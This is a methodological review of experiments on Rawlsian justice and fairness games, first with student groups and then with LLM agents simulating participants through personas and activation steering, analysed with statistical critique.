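These variations do little to answer the objection that the stakes were too small. The students could win at most about $40 in a session of one or two hours, whereas Rawls's parties decide the life chances of themselves and their descendants. The high-stakes version changed only the individual choices, and the losses version left the possible final payments unchanged, so neither put substantially more money at risk in the group's decision. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that their payments fell far short of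 life chances, but they point out that most groups still talked about annual incomes and a whole society. One student said, "What's best for society, we'd better figure, is best for us." Other groups moved back and forth between talking about society and talking about the cash they could win.

The booklet's wording may also have influenced the students' choices. The standard version told them at the start that lifetime income was partly the result of "genetic and social accidents", which is close to a premise of Rawls's own argument for redistribution. The version without the language of justice dropped this passage and called the principles "rules". Four of the six groups that read it still chose a floor, and their average floor was within $300 of the average for comparable groups that read the standard version. Six groups are too few to show more than that the choice of a floor did not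 depend entirely on the moral language.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also argue that they could not have steered students towards the floor constraint because they had expected groups to combine a floor with a range limit instead. But Frohlich and colleagues had set out to contrast Rawls's view with their own belief that people weigh several values at once, and two of the four principles students could choose combined values in this way.

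The earned-income version changed the task most. Students corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons over three rounds, and the experimenters taxed and redistributed the earnings after each round. The students chose a principle before they knew what the task would be, so they could not tell whether they would be good at it. Twelve of the 18 groups chose a floor constraint alone, and three more combined it with a range limit. That combination was not one of the four listed principles, and Deck and colleagues did not let their agents go beyond the list. The groups in this version had skipped the four paid choices, which weakens the suspicion that the practice tables had taught people to prefer a floor.

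Students did not turn against the principle after living under it. In the groups that had chosen for themselves, average output rose from 5.8 corrections in the first round to 7.0 in the last, and output among students who received transfers rose from 3.7 to 5.4. In the ten groups with an imposed floor of $9,900, recipients' output stayed at about three. Frohlich and Oppenheimer see this as an argument for democratic participation, but acknowledge that the imposed groups neither voted nor discussed the principles, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of voting from that of discussion.

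### Students who know who they are

People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know almost nothing about themselves, but the experimenters hid only the income class a student would draw or the task she would have to perform. The students still knew their talents, family backgrounds and prospects, and one remarked that he was planning to make "a hell of a lot of money". If such knowledge shaped the choices, the groups were not reasoning impartially.

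In reply, Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that they asked students about their politics, expected salaries, parents' employment and much else, and that these characteristics did not predict which principle a group chose. The characteristics also predicted individual preferences poorly. The best combination explained about 3% of the variation in students' initial support for the floor constraint. The Polish students, who were older on average and more in favour of redistribution, chose the same principle as the North Americans.

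The group-level test could easily miss a real influence, because nearly four in five groups made the same choice, leaving little variation to explain. The individual data are more convincing because the students' rankings differed much more. Even so, the students' prior attitudes did affect the level of the floor, which determines how much protection the poorest receive.

A related objection is that all the participants were university students, who seldom expect to end up at the bottom of the income distribution. Frohlich and Oppenheimer answer that students' income aspirations did not predict their preferences, but this finding comes only from comparing students with one another. They ask whether welfare recipients, the working poor or successful entrepreneurs would choose differently, and leave the question to later experiments.

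They also acknowledge that five people can come to trust one another in half an hour, and that larger groups might find unanimity much harder to reach. One of the earned-income groups chose a range limit of zero, which meant equal pay for all. Its members said they could trust five people to do their best but would never adopt such a rule for fifty million.

### Later experiments behind a veil

Other researchers, including Bond and Park (Korea and the United States, 1991) and Jackson and Hill (1995), repeated the group experiment under a unanimity rule. Teng, Wang and Yang review this work in *Justice, What Money Can Buy* and find little support for the difference principle. Studies in which people decided alone also found little support. Only 9% of participants followed the principle in a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues, and 13.7% did in a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch.

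In Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment, participants chose how to divide money between two positions without knowing which one they would occupy. The most productive option gave 240 units to one position and nothing to the other. Each step towards equality took 20 units from the richer position but added only 10 to the poorer, until both received 80. The difference principle requires this equal split, although its expected payoff is 80, compared with 120 for the most productive option.

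Teng and colleagues object that small sums of money are the wrong thing to divide. Rawls applied his principle to primary social goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which people need for almost any plan of life. Losing them at the start damages everything that comes later. To imitate this, the team added a second stage to Schildberg-Hörisch's game. Participants had two minutes to move on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints, earning 30 units for each success. A numerical scale made the task much easier, but only participants who had received at least 75 units in the first stage could see it. Only an equal split, with 80 units each, guaranteed the scale to both positions.

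Let d be the number of extra sliders a person can place with the scale. She is certain to get the scale under equal shares but has only an even chance of getting it under the unequal division. Equal shares therefore raise her expected earnings in the second stage by ½ × 30 × d = 15d units and lower them in the first by 40. She gains overall if 15d is greater than 40, which requires at least three extra sliders.

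Under these conditions, a majority followed the difference principle. When Teng and colleagues reduced the cost of losing the scale, more than a third still did. They regard this as support for Rawls, who presented the principle as a rational choice for people with a great deal to lose. But a participant who cared only about her own expected earnings could also choose equal shares, so the experiment does not show any special concern for the worst-off. It does suggest that the near-total rejection of the maximum floor in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions may not extend to decisions in which the lowest position also closes off later opportunities. A student who drew the lowest class in those sessions lost a few dollars, and her prospects stayed the same.

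## The justice experiment repeated with groups of LLM agents

Deck and colleagues ran the same game with LLM agents instead of people. They compared 33 groups of agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models with a human baseline, the 34 groups in *Choosing Justice* that played for gains at ordinary stakes. They then ran 66 groups on Chinese and other American models, and 102 on Gemini with prompts in English, Mandarin or Spanish. They published the study in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

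Like the students, the agents first ranked the four principles, then made individual choices with payoffs, discussed the principles as a group, voted, and ranked them again. Deck and colleagues concluded that agents and people favour the same principle, the floor constraint, but that agents converge on it more strongly. Judging that conclusion requires knowing which parts of adapting the experiment for LLMs made agreement easier or harder, and why some of the human groups failed to agree.

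### Turning a model into a student

Deck and colleagues instructed the agents to behave like college students. This keeps the original type of participant, to the extent that a model's training text describes how students talk and what they want. But the original students also differed from one another. Frohlich and Oppenheimer measured attitudes to redistribution with four statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The North American students averaged 13.3 out of 20 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a group of five would usually include people who disagreed about redistribution before anyone spoke. An instruction to act like a student does not create that spread, so any disagreement among the agents has to come from chance, the discussion or differences between models.

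The persona also fits poorly with the veil of ignorance, which is supposed to hide from people who they are. A model without a persona has no age, income or family to forget. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models in Rawls's thought experiment, argues that such a model could therefore in principle come closer to Rawls's chooser than a person can, though it still has a cultural location because it depends on text that people wrote. The student persona is the natural choice for a comparison with students, but in a test of Rawls's argument it puts back some of what the veil removes. Deck and colleagues varied the language of the persona but not its content, so its influence on the results remains unknown.

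Each agent kept its own notes, which it could rewrite up to a fixed number of characters. The notes let it learn from the practice rounds. An agent that drew the lowest income class under the maximum average could write down how little it had received, much as a student would remember being paid 60 cents. Unlike a student, who forgets without deciding to, an agent chose what to keep and lost the rest. During the discussion, the program also supplied a shared record of what everyone had said, up to a limit, so the agents could consult each other's exact words, while the students had to rely on memory.

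Changing the prompt language changes the wording of the task and the part of the training text that the wording most resembles, but keeps the task and payoffs the same. This differs from recruiting Spanish or Chinese students because the same Gemini models answered in all three languages.

Temperature, which controls how random each answer is, has no human counterpart. Deck and colleagues chose 33 groups, not 34, so they could divide them equally among three settings: zero, a random value between 0 and 1, and a random value between 0 and 1.5.

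### Ten rounds and a standing invitation to vote

The students talked freely, for about 25 minutes on average. The agents took equal turns in a randomized order, for at most ten rounds by default, so a group of five could make up to 50 statements. As in the original experiment, participants could hear one another's arguments before a binding decision. But no agent could interrupt or dominate the discussion, or stay silent, because the program rejected statements below a minimum length and prompted the agent again. A student with a mild objection could let it go by saying nothing, while an agent had to make a statement every round and so had a new chance each time to object or concede.

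The time rule also changed from a minimum to a maximum. Students had to talk for at least five minutes, and a group that deadlocked could resume its discussion. The agents had at most ten rounds, a limit Deck and colleagues set to control computing costs. They cite earlier work in which the speaking order and the stopping point affected the outcome of debates among agents. They did not report runs with other limits, so some of the groups that failed to agree might have succeeded with more rounds.

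Participants in both studies decided when to vote. In each round, the program asked the agents whether they wanted to start voting, and a confirmation step followed, so the agents received up to ten reminders that they could finish. A student who wanted to stop talking had to propose it in front of four others who might want to continue. The reminders probably made early votes more common. It is harder to guess whether they also made agreement more common, since a group that votes too soon can fail to agree.

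Both experiments used secret ballots. Deck and colleagues replaced the students' votes between pairs of principles with a two-stage ballot in which the program checked that each vote was valid. The ballot still required unanimity, but a shorter procedure gives a doubtful participant fewer chances to hold out.

Deck and colleagues also gave each agent something the students never had, a private prompt before speaking that asked for a "strategic assessment" of the discussion. They meant this to stand in for the silent thinking people do in conversation. But a student might have thought about anything, including what was fair or what would pay best, whereas the word "strategic" directs an agent towards the other participants and how to deal with them. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, was already running at its high reasoning setting, so it could think before answering even without the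 extra prompt. Running the experiment without the prompt would show whether the prompt affected the votes.

### Money, comprehension and the list of principles

Agents had a bank balance instead of cash, and the prompt showed it at every interaction along with their name, role and notes. The payoff arithmetic is the same as in the human experiment, including the report of what the other principles would have paid. But a bad draw has no real consequence for an agent, which cannot spend the balance or miss it. The constant display may still affect how an agent argues about justice, because it keeps the agent's own earnings in view.

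For the group stage, Frohlich and Oppenheimer announced much higher stakes without revealing the distributions. Deck and colleagues multiplied the original distributions by a random factor between 2 and 6. A lowest income that paid $1.30 in the first practice round would then add between $2.60 and $7.80 to the balance. This raises the stakes numerically, but it is unclear what the larger number changes for an agent that cannot use money.

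The omitted comprehension test is a more serious loss. In the original test, students looked at four new distributions with lowest incomes of $10,000, $13,000, $11,000 and $12,000 and averages of $20,000, $16,000, $18,000 and $19,000. In one question, they had to pick the distribution that a floor constraint of $11,500 would select. Only the second and fourth meet the constraint, and the fourth is correct because it has the higher average. Someone who confused the floor constraint with the maximum floor would choose the second. The agents received explanations of the principles but never had to show they could apply them.

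Every question had a fixed answer that a program could mark, so the test would have been among the easiest parts of the study to carry over. Without it, the results are ambiguous, because some groups of agents chose the maximum floor in large numbers, and a passed test would have made it much easier to interpret that vote as a preference. The agents also could not ask the experimenter for clarification, because Deck and colleagues could not guarantee that another model would answer correctly.

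Finally, Deck and colleagues barred groups from voting for new principles to keep the range of options manageable, and justified this by stating that none had emerged in the original study. The published results for the 34 baseline groups do list only the four standard principles. But three of the groups that earned their income combined a floor with a range limit, and two defined their floor by a formula instead of a dollar amount.

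Frohlich and Oppenheimer counted the three combinations as ordinary floor constraints in their main results table and separated them only in an appendix. If a baseline group had also combined principles, the main table might not show it. The statement is therefore wrong for the study as a whole and hard to verify for the baseline. The ban may also have affected agreement, because the agents could not adopt an obvious compromise when some members wanted a floor and others wanted to limit inequality, which is to combine the two.

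### What the groups chose

| Participants | Groups | Floor constraint | Maximum floor | Maximum average | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 agents | 33 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agents on Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents on other US models | 33 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini agents, English | 34 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
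| Gemini agents, Mandarin | 34 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini agents, Spanish | 34 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

The floor constraint was the most common choice in every configuration, although among the Chinese models only one more group chose it than chose the maximum floor. The main Gemini runs and the later English runs used the same models and gave nearly identical results. In each, 88% of groups chose the floor constraint, so the result is stable for these models and this procedure.

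Deck and colleagues used the first two rows of figures to compare the agents with people. The floor constraint won in 88% of the Gemini groups and 68% of the student groups, while 9% of the Gemini groups and 21% of the student groups failed to agree. They describe the agents as more homogeneous, with "stronger aggregation dynamics", meaning that individual views combined more readily into a common one.

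### Do agents agree more than people?

Chance alone could produce a gap of this size fairly easily. The paper's results section gives counts and percentages but no significance test. Fisher's exact test can be run on those counts. It holds the totals fixed and calculates how often a split at least as improbable would occur if agents and people had the same underlying tendency. For 29 of 33 against 23 of 34, that is about 8% of the time (p = 0.077), which is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. For the failures to agree, 3 of 33 against 7 of 34, it is about 30%.

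The human figures have a larger problem. The baseline's seven failures are the seven Warsaw groups whose discussions the experimenters mistakenly cut off after five minutes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report no other failures in the study, and they list these seven under ordinary stakes with gains, the version that Deck and colleagues used as their baseline.

Without the seven groups, 23 of 27 student groups (85%) chose the floor constraint, which is not significantly different from the agents' 88% (p = 1.0). But this calculation inflates the students' percentage, because it drops the Warsaw groups that failed under the shortened procedure and keeps those that succeeded under it. Leaving out all the Warsaw groups makes more sense.

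The book's comparison of the two regions under ordinary conditions lists 14 North American groups, which all chose the floor constraint, and 12 Polish groups, of which nine chose the floor constraint, two a range constraint and one the maximum average. The only baseline group not among these 26 or the seven failures is the one that chose the maximum floor. It must have been Polish too, because without it there would be only 19 Polish groups of five, or 95 students, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer report questionnaire answers from as many as 99.

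| Part of the human baseline | Groups | Floor constraint | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Warsaw | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

Every student group that did anything other than agree on a floor constraint was therefore in Warsaw. Those groups also differed from the North American ones in country and attitudes, so their shorter discussion time may not explain all 11 exceptions. Still, in the North American sessions, which followed the intended procedure, the students were at least as uniform as the agents. Deck and colleagues describe the human study's language as primarily English, adding "flawed Polish", but more than half of the groups in their baseline came from Warsaw.

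Fourteen groups are too few to establish that North American students always choose a floor. Across all versions of the experiment, including those with losses or earned income, 54 of 68 North American groups (79%) chose one. The Gemini agents' 88% falls between this figure and the 100% in the baseline version.

The North American groups, however, reached agreement more often than the agents. All 63 that needed unanimity achieved it, whereas three of the 33 Gemini groups did not (p = 0.04). This does not show that agents are worse at agreeing, because the agents had a limit of ten rounds and the students could continue. In that respect, the agents' situation was more like Warsaw's than North America's. A proper comparison would have to give agents and people equivalent opportunities to continue after a deadlock.

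Running more agent groups would not have corrected the mistake. With ten times as many groups and the same success rate (290 of 330), Fisher's test against the 34 student groups would give a p-value below 0.01. The difference would look well established, but it would still come from a procedural error in Warsaw. Deck and colleagues matched the human sample size so that the ease of running more agents would not create this kind of asymmetry.

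Their evidence about individuals is less vulnerable to the Warsaw error. They compared each participant's first ranking with the last and found that agents moved closer to the group's eventual choice than students did. The movement among people was modest. On Frohlich and Oppenheimer's scale, which ran from 0 for last place to 30 for first, the average score of the floor constraint rose from 24.2 just before the group stage to 26.0 after it. Most unanimous groups still had a member who privately preferred another principle, even though the groups had plenty of time.

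So the agents probably ended up with more uniform stated preferences than the students, even if their group decisions were no more uniform. Replacing students with LLM agents could explain this in at least two ways. Agents that share a model and a persona are likely to start out alike, and the English and Mandarin runs began with concentrated rankings. An agent also has notes about the discussion in its prompt when it gives its final ranking, so it may repeat their conclusion, whereas a student could leave the discussion unconvinced without having written anything down.

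### What the choice of model changed

The comparisons between sets of agents do not depend on the human baseline, and they show differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. The clearest difference is in how often groups chose the maximum floor, the principle that represents Rawls's view and that students almost never chose. Fourteen of the 33 groups using Chinese models chose it, compared with four using the other US models (p = 0.01) and none in the main Gemini runs.

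Deck and colleagues attribute this to two "ecosystems", one Chinese and one American. The Chinese set was DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B. The American set was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. But Gemini is also American, and its agents chose the floor constraint in eight more groups than the American set did (p = 0.04). The Chinese and American sets differed by only six groups on that measure, which could easily be due to chance (p about 0.2). Country of origin therefore cannot account for how strongly agents favour the floor constraint.

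It might account for the votes for the maximum floor, but the sets differ in other ways. The Qwen model has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about three billion at a time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion and ran with extended reasoning. xAI built Grok Code Fast for programming. A smaller model may follow a long discussion less accurately, and a programming model may treat the task as an optimization problem.

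Separate results for each model would distinguish a tendency the models share from the habits of one model, but the published totals pool the three models in each set. If each model ran 11 groups by itself, at least two of the Chinese models must have produced votes for the maximum floor, but one of them could have contributed 11 of the 14. A single American model could have contributed all four votes in its set. If Deck and colleagues instead mixed models within groups, one persistent agent might have persuaded the others.

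The missing comprehension test matters most here, because a group might choose the maximum floor either to give priority to the poorest or because an agent misunderstood how a constraint works. Choosing the maximum floor and setting a floor constraint can also lead to the same result, since a sufficiently high constraint selects the distribution with the highest floor. The published counts record which principle each group chose but not the level of its floor, although people disagreed mostly about that level. Some of the 15 Chinese-model groups with a floor constraint may have wanted nearly the same distribution as the 14 that chose the maximum floor, and the 29 Gemini groups may have wanted quite different floors under the same principle.

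### What the language changed

With Spanish prompts, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four in English (p = 0.006), and only half of the Spanish groups chose the floor constraint. But among groups that did agree, 17 of 19 chose it in Spanish, all 30 in English, and 27 of 28 in Mandarin. This suggests that the Spanish-language agents did not have a different view of justice. Unlike changing the models, which affected what groups decided, changing the language mainly affected whether they reached a decision.

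The individual rankings offer a partial explanation. Spanish-language agents disagreed more from the start and kept more of their disagreement through the discussion. They made their first rankings before anyone had spoken, so the ten-round limit and the voting procedure cannot have caused the initial disagreement. An earlier study by Yan Leng, which Deck and colleagues cite, also found that language affected economic judgments. Prompts in Spanish and French produced more human-like aversion to losses than prompts in English and Chinese. However, this finding doesn't explain why Spanish-language agents would disagree with one another.

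The initial differences may not account for all 15 failures. A group could run out of rounds while its members were still persuading each other, vote too early after one of the program's reminders, split between two principles, or agree on a floor constraint but not on the amount. An agent could also cast a ballot that the program rejected as invalid, perhaps because a translated instruction was less clear. The results group all of these under "no agreement", but only some of them involve a disagreement about what is fair. The discussion transcripts and ballots might show why each group failed.

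The table also combines groups run at temperature zero with groups run at higher temperatures, whose answers were much more random, so it does not show whether failures became more common as temperature rose. The 34 groups in each language cannot be divided evenly among the three temperature settings, as the 33 in the main comparison could. A difference of one or two groups would not explain the gap between Spanish and English, but it could matter for smaller differences, such as 30 against 27.

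Pooling also affects the statistical tests, because Fisher's test treats the groups as independent. At temperature zero, groups with the same model and prompts differ only through details such as speaking order and the random payoffs, so they may produce almost the same discussion. If so, the 33 groups provide less information than 33 independent groups would, and the true p-values are higher than those given here. The differences in votes for the maximum floor and in Spanish failures are large enough to remain significant after some correction, but the difference of eight groups between the two American sets might not be.

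All nine models date from 2025, and Deck and colleagues describe such findings as snapshots that may change whenever developers update or replace a model. They have published their code and prompts, so others can repeat the experiment with newer models. A rerun could also restore the comprehension test, report results separately for each model and temperature, and record the reason for each group's failure.

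## Splitting a sum of money: the ultimatum and dictator games

The ultimatum and dictator games are much simpler than a group deliberation because participants don't discuss anything and each usually makes a single decision. Apart from payment, the main things to examine are therefore how researchers create the participants and how they word the instructions.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. A proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In the dictator game, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described in 1986, the responder cannot reject the offer.

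People give away more money, and reject more offers, than they would if they cared only about money. If that were all they cared about, a responder would accept any positive offer, a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest possible amount, and a dictator would give nothing. *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton) cites human studies in which proposers most often offered 40% to 50% of the money and responders rejected offers of 10% about 90% of the time. In the dictator game, people give away about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis.

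A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a high offer out of self-interest. If a proposer with $100 offers x and the responder accepts with probability p(x), the proposer can expect to earn (100 − x) × p(x). For example, if responders accepted a $10 offer 10% of the time and a $40 offer 95% of the time, the proposer could expect to earn $9 from the first offer and $57 from the second. Even a greedy proposer should therefore make high offers to people who are likely to reject low ones. Recipients in the dictator game can't reject what they are given, so dictators' gifts are better evidence of generosity or of a fairness norm.

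Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a formula that shows how a norm could produce these gifts. Applied to a dictator who has £10 and gives g, where the norm is to give half, it becomes

u = (10 − g) − γ(5 − g)² for g below 5.

Here u is her satisfaction and γ is how much she minds falling short of the norm. She does best by giving 5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that number is negative. With γ = 0.25 she gives £3, and with γ at 0.1 or below she gives nothing. Two dictators can therefore agree on what is fair and still give different amounts.

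### One responder's trial

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) published the prompt they gave to responders. Next to a typical laboratory trial, it looks like this:

| | Person in a laboratory | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Written instructions | The same rules in a prompt, with tokens that "have real monetary value" |
| Offer | Another participant chooses it | A program inserts a number, from 10 to 90 out of 100 |
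| Answer | Accept or reject | "Accept" or "Reject", with another request if the answer has the wrong format |
| Result of rejecting | Two people lose money | A program records the answer |
| Other responders | Different people | Copies of the same model with different ID numbers |

The agent's prompt keeps almost all the wording of the human experiment, but the proposer it mentions does not exist. A person who rejects $10 out of $100 gives up $10 to take $90 from someone who treated her badly. When an agent rejects the same offer, no one loses money, so its answer is closer to a statement about which offers deserve punishment.

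The agent also receives each offer in a separate call, with no memory of the others. Fan and colleagues plotted the share of 40 agents that accepted each offer size and defined the acceptance threshold as the point where that share crossed 50%. Such a curve rises gradually for people because some will accept $20 and others hold out for $40, but with 40 copies of one model, the slope mainly reflects the randomness of the model's answers.

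### Models without a persona

In the simplest setup, the model gets the rules and no description of who it is. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes an early dictator experiment of this kind by Brookins and colleagues, in which the model gave more on average than people do. It never kept all the money, though some people do.

Newer models often lean the same way. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the eight models it tested typically chose an equal split. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 46.4%. But in *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), Qwen 2.5-7B gave only $15 out of $100, and the version of that model in *Benevolent Dictators?* was also the most inclined to keep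 money. Whether LLMs are more generous than people therefore depends on the model.

Bare models also differ as proposers in the ultimatum game. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) found that GPT-4o's offers centred on 40 coins out of 100, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's peaked at 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 almost every time. An offer of 40 is ordinary for one person, but it would be unusual for almost everyone in a human population to offer exactly that amount. As responders, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20.

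Models can also get closer to human results without personas. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had models without personas play 121 two-player games where each player cooperates or defects. Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rates correlated at 0.89 with those of more than 500 people. But when they asked the model for only the letter of its choice, cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared once they had the model reason through a series of steps and used a second model to filter out illogical answers.

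The same procedure made Qwen2.5-7B follow the game-theoretic prediction for selfish players (a correlation of 0.93), so it does not make every model behave like people. Still, the human results were available throughout, so translation hacking was possible. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also preregistered predictions for games that people had not yet played, which would be a harder test.

### Written personas and separate players

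Changing one word in a persona can change the result. Llama gave away 49.1% of the money when Zhang and colleagues told it that it was a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1% when they wrote "selfish" instead. The generous persona had little effect because Llama already split the money almost equally without a persona. The selfish persona came closest to the human average of 28%, but this does not make it a good model of an ordinary person, since an experimenter can reach a human average by choosing the right adjective.

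Personas are also hard to adjust finely. In the study by Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B normally began accepting ultimatum offers at about 30 tokens, and an altruistic persona lowered that threshold to 10. In a lottery task, describing the agents as "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect, while "slightly" made them gamble at very poor odds. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varies a personality trait more gradually, by setting a point between a prompt that describes a high level of the trait and one that describes a low level. It then tracks how much the model gives in a dictator game as that point moves.

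Sreedhar and Chilton tested whether using a separate agent for each player makes a difference. In one version, a single model wrote strategies for both the proposer and the responder, then narrated five rounds of splitting $1. In the other, two agents played each other, and neither could see the other's personality. Each player was either "greedy" or "fair", and each of the four pairings played ten games.

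| Share of games judged consistent with human behaviour | Fair proposer, fair responder | Fair, greedy | Greedy, fair | Greedy, greedy | All 40 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, separate agents | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, one model for both | 100% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, separate agents | 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5, one model for both | 30% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 42.5% |

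With GPT-4, every failure involved the strategy written before play. A proposer's strategy might cover rejection but not acceptance, or a responder meant to be greedy might plan to accept 40 cents. Writing one strategy at a time seems to help, but the separate agents also ran in a more elaborate system, with private biographies and initial plans, which may account for some of the improvement.

Sreedhar and Chilton set ranges based on human studies and checked whether each agent stayed within the range for its personality. A greedy responder failed if it accepted an even split in the first round, although most real responders would accept one. The 87.5% therefore mostly measures how well the agents acted out their assigned personalities, and it doesn't show that their offers and rejections were distributed like those of a group of people.

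The prompts did not explain the rules, because both models could work them out from the name of the game. Sreedhar and Chilton thought it unlikely that the models were repeating examples from their training text, since the single model did so badly. That argument is weak, because a model can know the typical results of a famous game and still write an incomplete strategy when it has to produce two at once. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises the same concern about its finding that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more offers, as it does with people. The paper notes that descriptions of this effect are probably common in training data.

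### Agents with the measured traits of real people

An adjective like "fair" gives every agent the same character. Kitadai and colleagues tried to make agents vary as people do, using data from a survey of 1,000 people in the United States who had answered questions with money at stake. The survey measured 21 traits, including altruism, patience, dislike of having less than others, and willingness to punish. Each agent received one respondent's scores, age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test.

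Kitadai and colleagues put the scores into the prompt as numbers, where 0 was the average and 1 was one standard deviation above it. One agent scored about 0.82 for anti-social punishment and about 0.11 for avoiding risk when there was something to gain. They told the agent to play as someone with this personality, then gave it the instructions from a set of classroom experiments, adding that each coin was worth 10 cents. They compared 1,000 such agents with the classroom results, and also tried a shorter persona with six of the traits.

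They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. Lower numbers mean a closer match:

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
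| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

*(all distances × 0.01)*

The traits brought the agents closer to the human data in every case, and responders more than proposers. For GPT-4o, the full set of 21 traits cut the responders' distance from the human data by 69% and the proposers' by 18%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder only has to judge an offer, which depends on traits such as dislike of inequality, while a proposer has to predict another person's reaction. But Gemini's responders were further from the human data with all 21 traits than with six, possibly because the model applied each score too literally and rejected too many offers.

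However, the comparison with bare models is somewhat unfair. Kitadai and colleagues asked all 1,000 bare proposers the same question at temperature zero, so almost nothing could make their offers differ. Nearly any variation in the prompt could have brought the offers closer to a human distribution. A useful control would shuffle the scores so that each agent had a random mixture of different people's traits. If the shuffled agents matched the human data equally well, the real combinations of traits would not be contributing to the match.

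The study also cannot show that an agent behaves like the person whose scores it has, because the survey and the classroom games involved different people. A group of agents might reject the right number of offers even if the agents that reject them don't match the people who would. This may not matter for predicting an average, but it would matter a great deal to a researcher who wanted to know which kinds of people reject unfair offers.

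### Changing the model's activations

All these methods add text to the prompt, so they change what the participant reads as well as who the participant is. A persona that mentions greed or altruism may also reveal what the experiment is about. Activation steering avoids this problem by altering the model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces internally as it processes a prompt. The instructions can then stay exactly the same as those given to human participants.

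Zhang and colleagues began with two prompts that differed only in the words "generous" and "selfish" and recorded how the activations differed. To analyse the difference, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. They selected 2,048 features that distinguished the two prompts consistently across several wordings. They then built a vector f from about a third of these features and added it to the activations h:

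h′ = h + αf.

A positive α pushes the model towards the generous pattern, and a negative α pushes it towards the selfish one. With a neutral prompt, positive values moved dictators towards an equal split and negative values towards giving nothing. The same vector also shifted offers and minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game. In the trust game, it raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, or lowered it to 2.8%. It hardly changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not simply making the model produce larger numbers.

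These results are good evidence that the model reuses something across the games, but they do not show that it has a consistent character without steering. The unsteered model gave away 46.4% of its money as a dictator, when it could get nothing back, but invested only 16.4% in a game where the other player could return some of the money.

Sun and Zhang made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from the model's altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. Steering with this vector raised dictators' gifts from $15 to as much as $55. Steering away from altruism worked poorly, and strong negative steering increased some offers. At extreme settings, the model's reasons no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

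Its language could also change more than its behaviour. In a game where the model decided how much to pay someone it had harmed, strong steering tripled another model's rating of its altruism but raised the payment by only 50%. A replication that scored the agents' explanations would therefore have found a much larger effect than one that measured their payments.

Fairness norms depend on what people expect of each other. In the same study, Sun and Zhang made a separate vector for the expectation that others will be altruistic, and it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the original altruism vector did. An experimenter might therefore be able to change an agent's expectations without changing its own generosity much, and see whether its choices change as a result. Bicchieri and Xiao did something similar with human dictators by giving them different information.

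Fan and colleagues compared steering the activations of Llama-3.3-70B with prompting it. One steering method boosted a feature labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". Another used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognize a trait from the activations and gives a direction to push them in. By adjusting the strength of the push, they could set the responders' acceptance threshold at chosen points between 30 and 60 tokens. A researcher could use this control to give agents different thresholds, in the proportions found among people.

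Prompts could do nearly as well in this game. Fan and colleagues put six worked examples with reasoning in the prompt, and the threshold moved between roughly 10 and 40 tokens as they varied how many of the examples showed the offer being accepted. But such examples come close to telling the agent what to answer.

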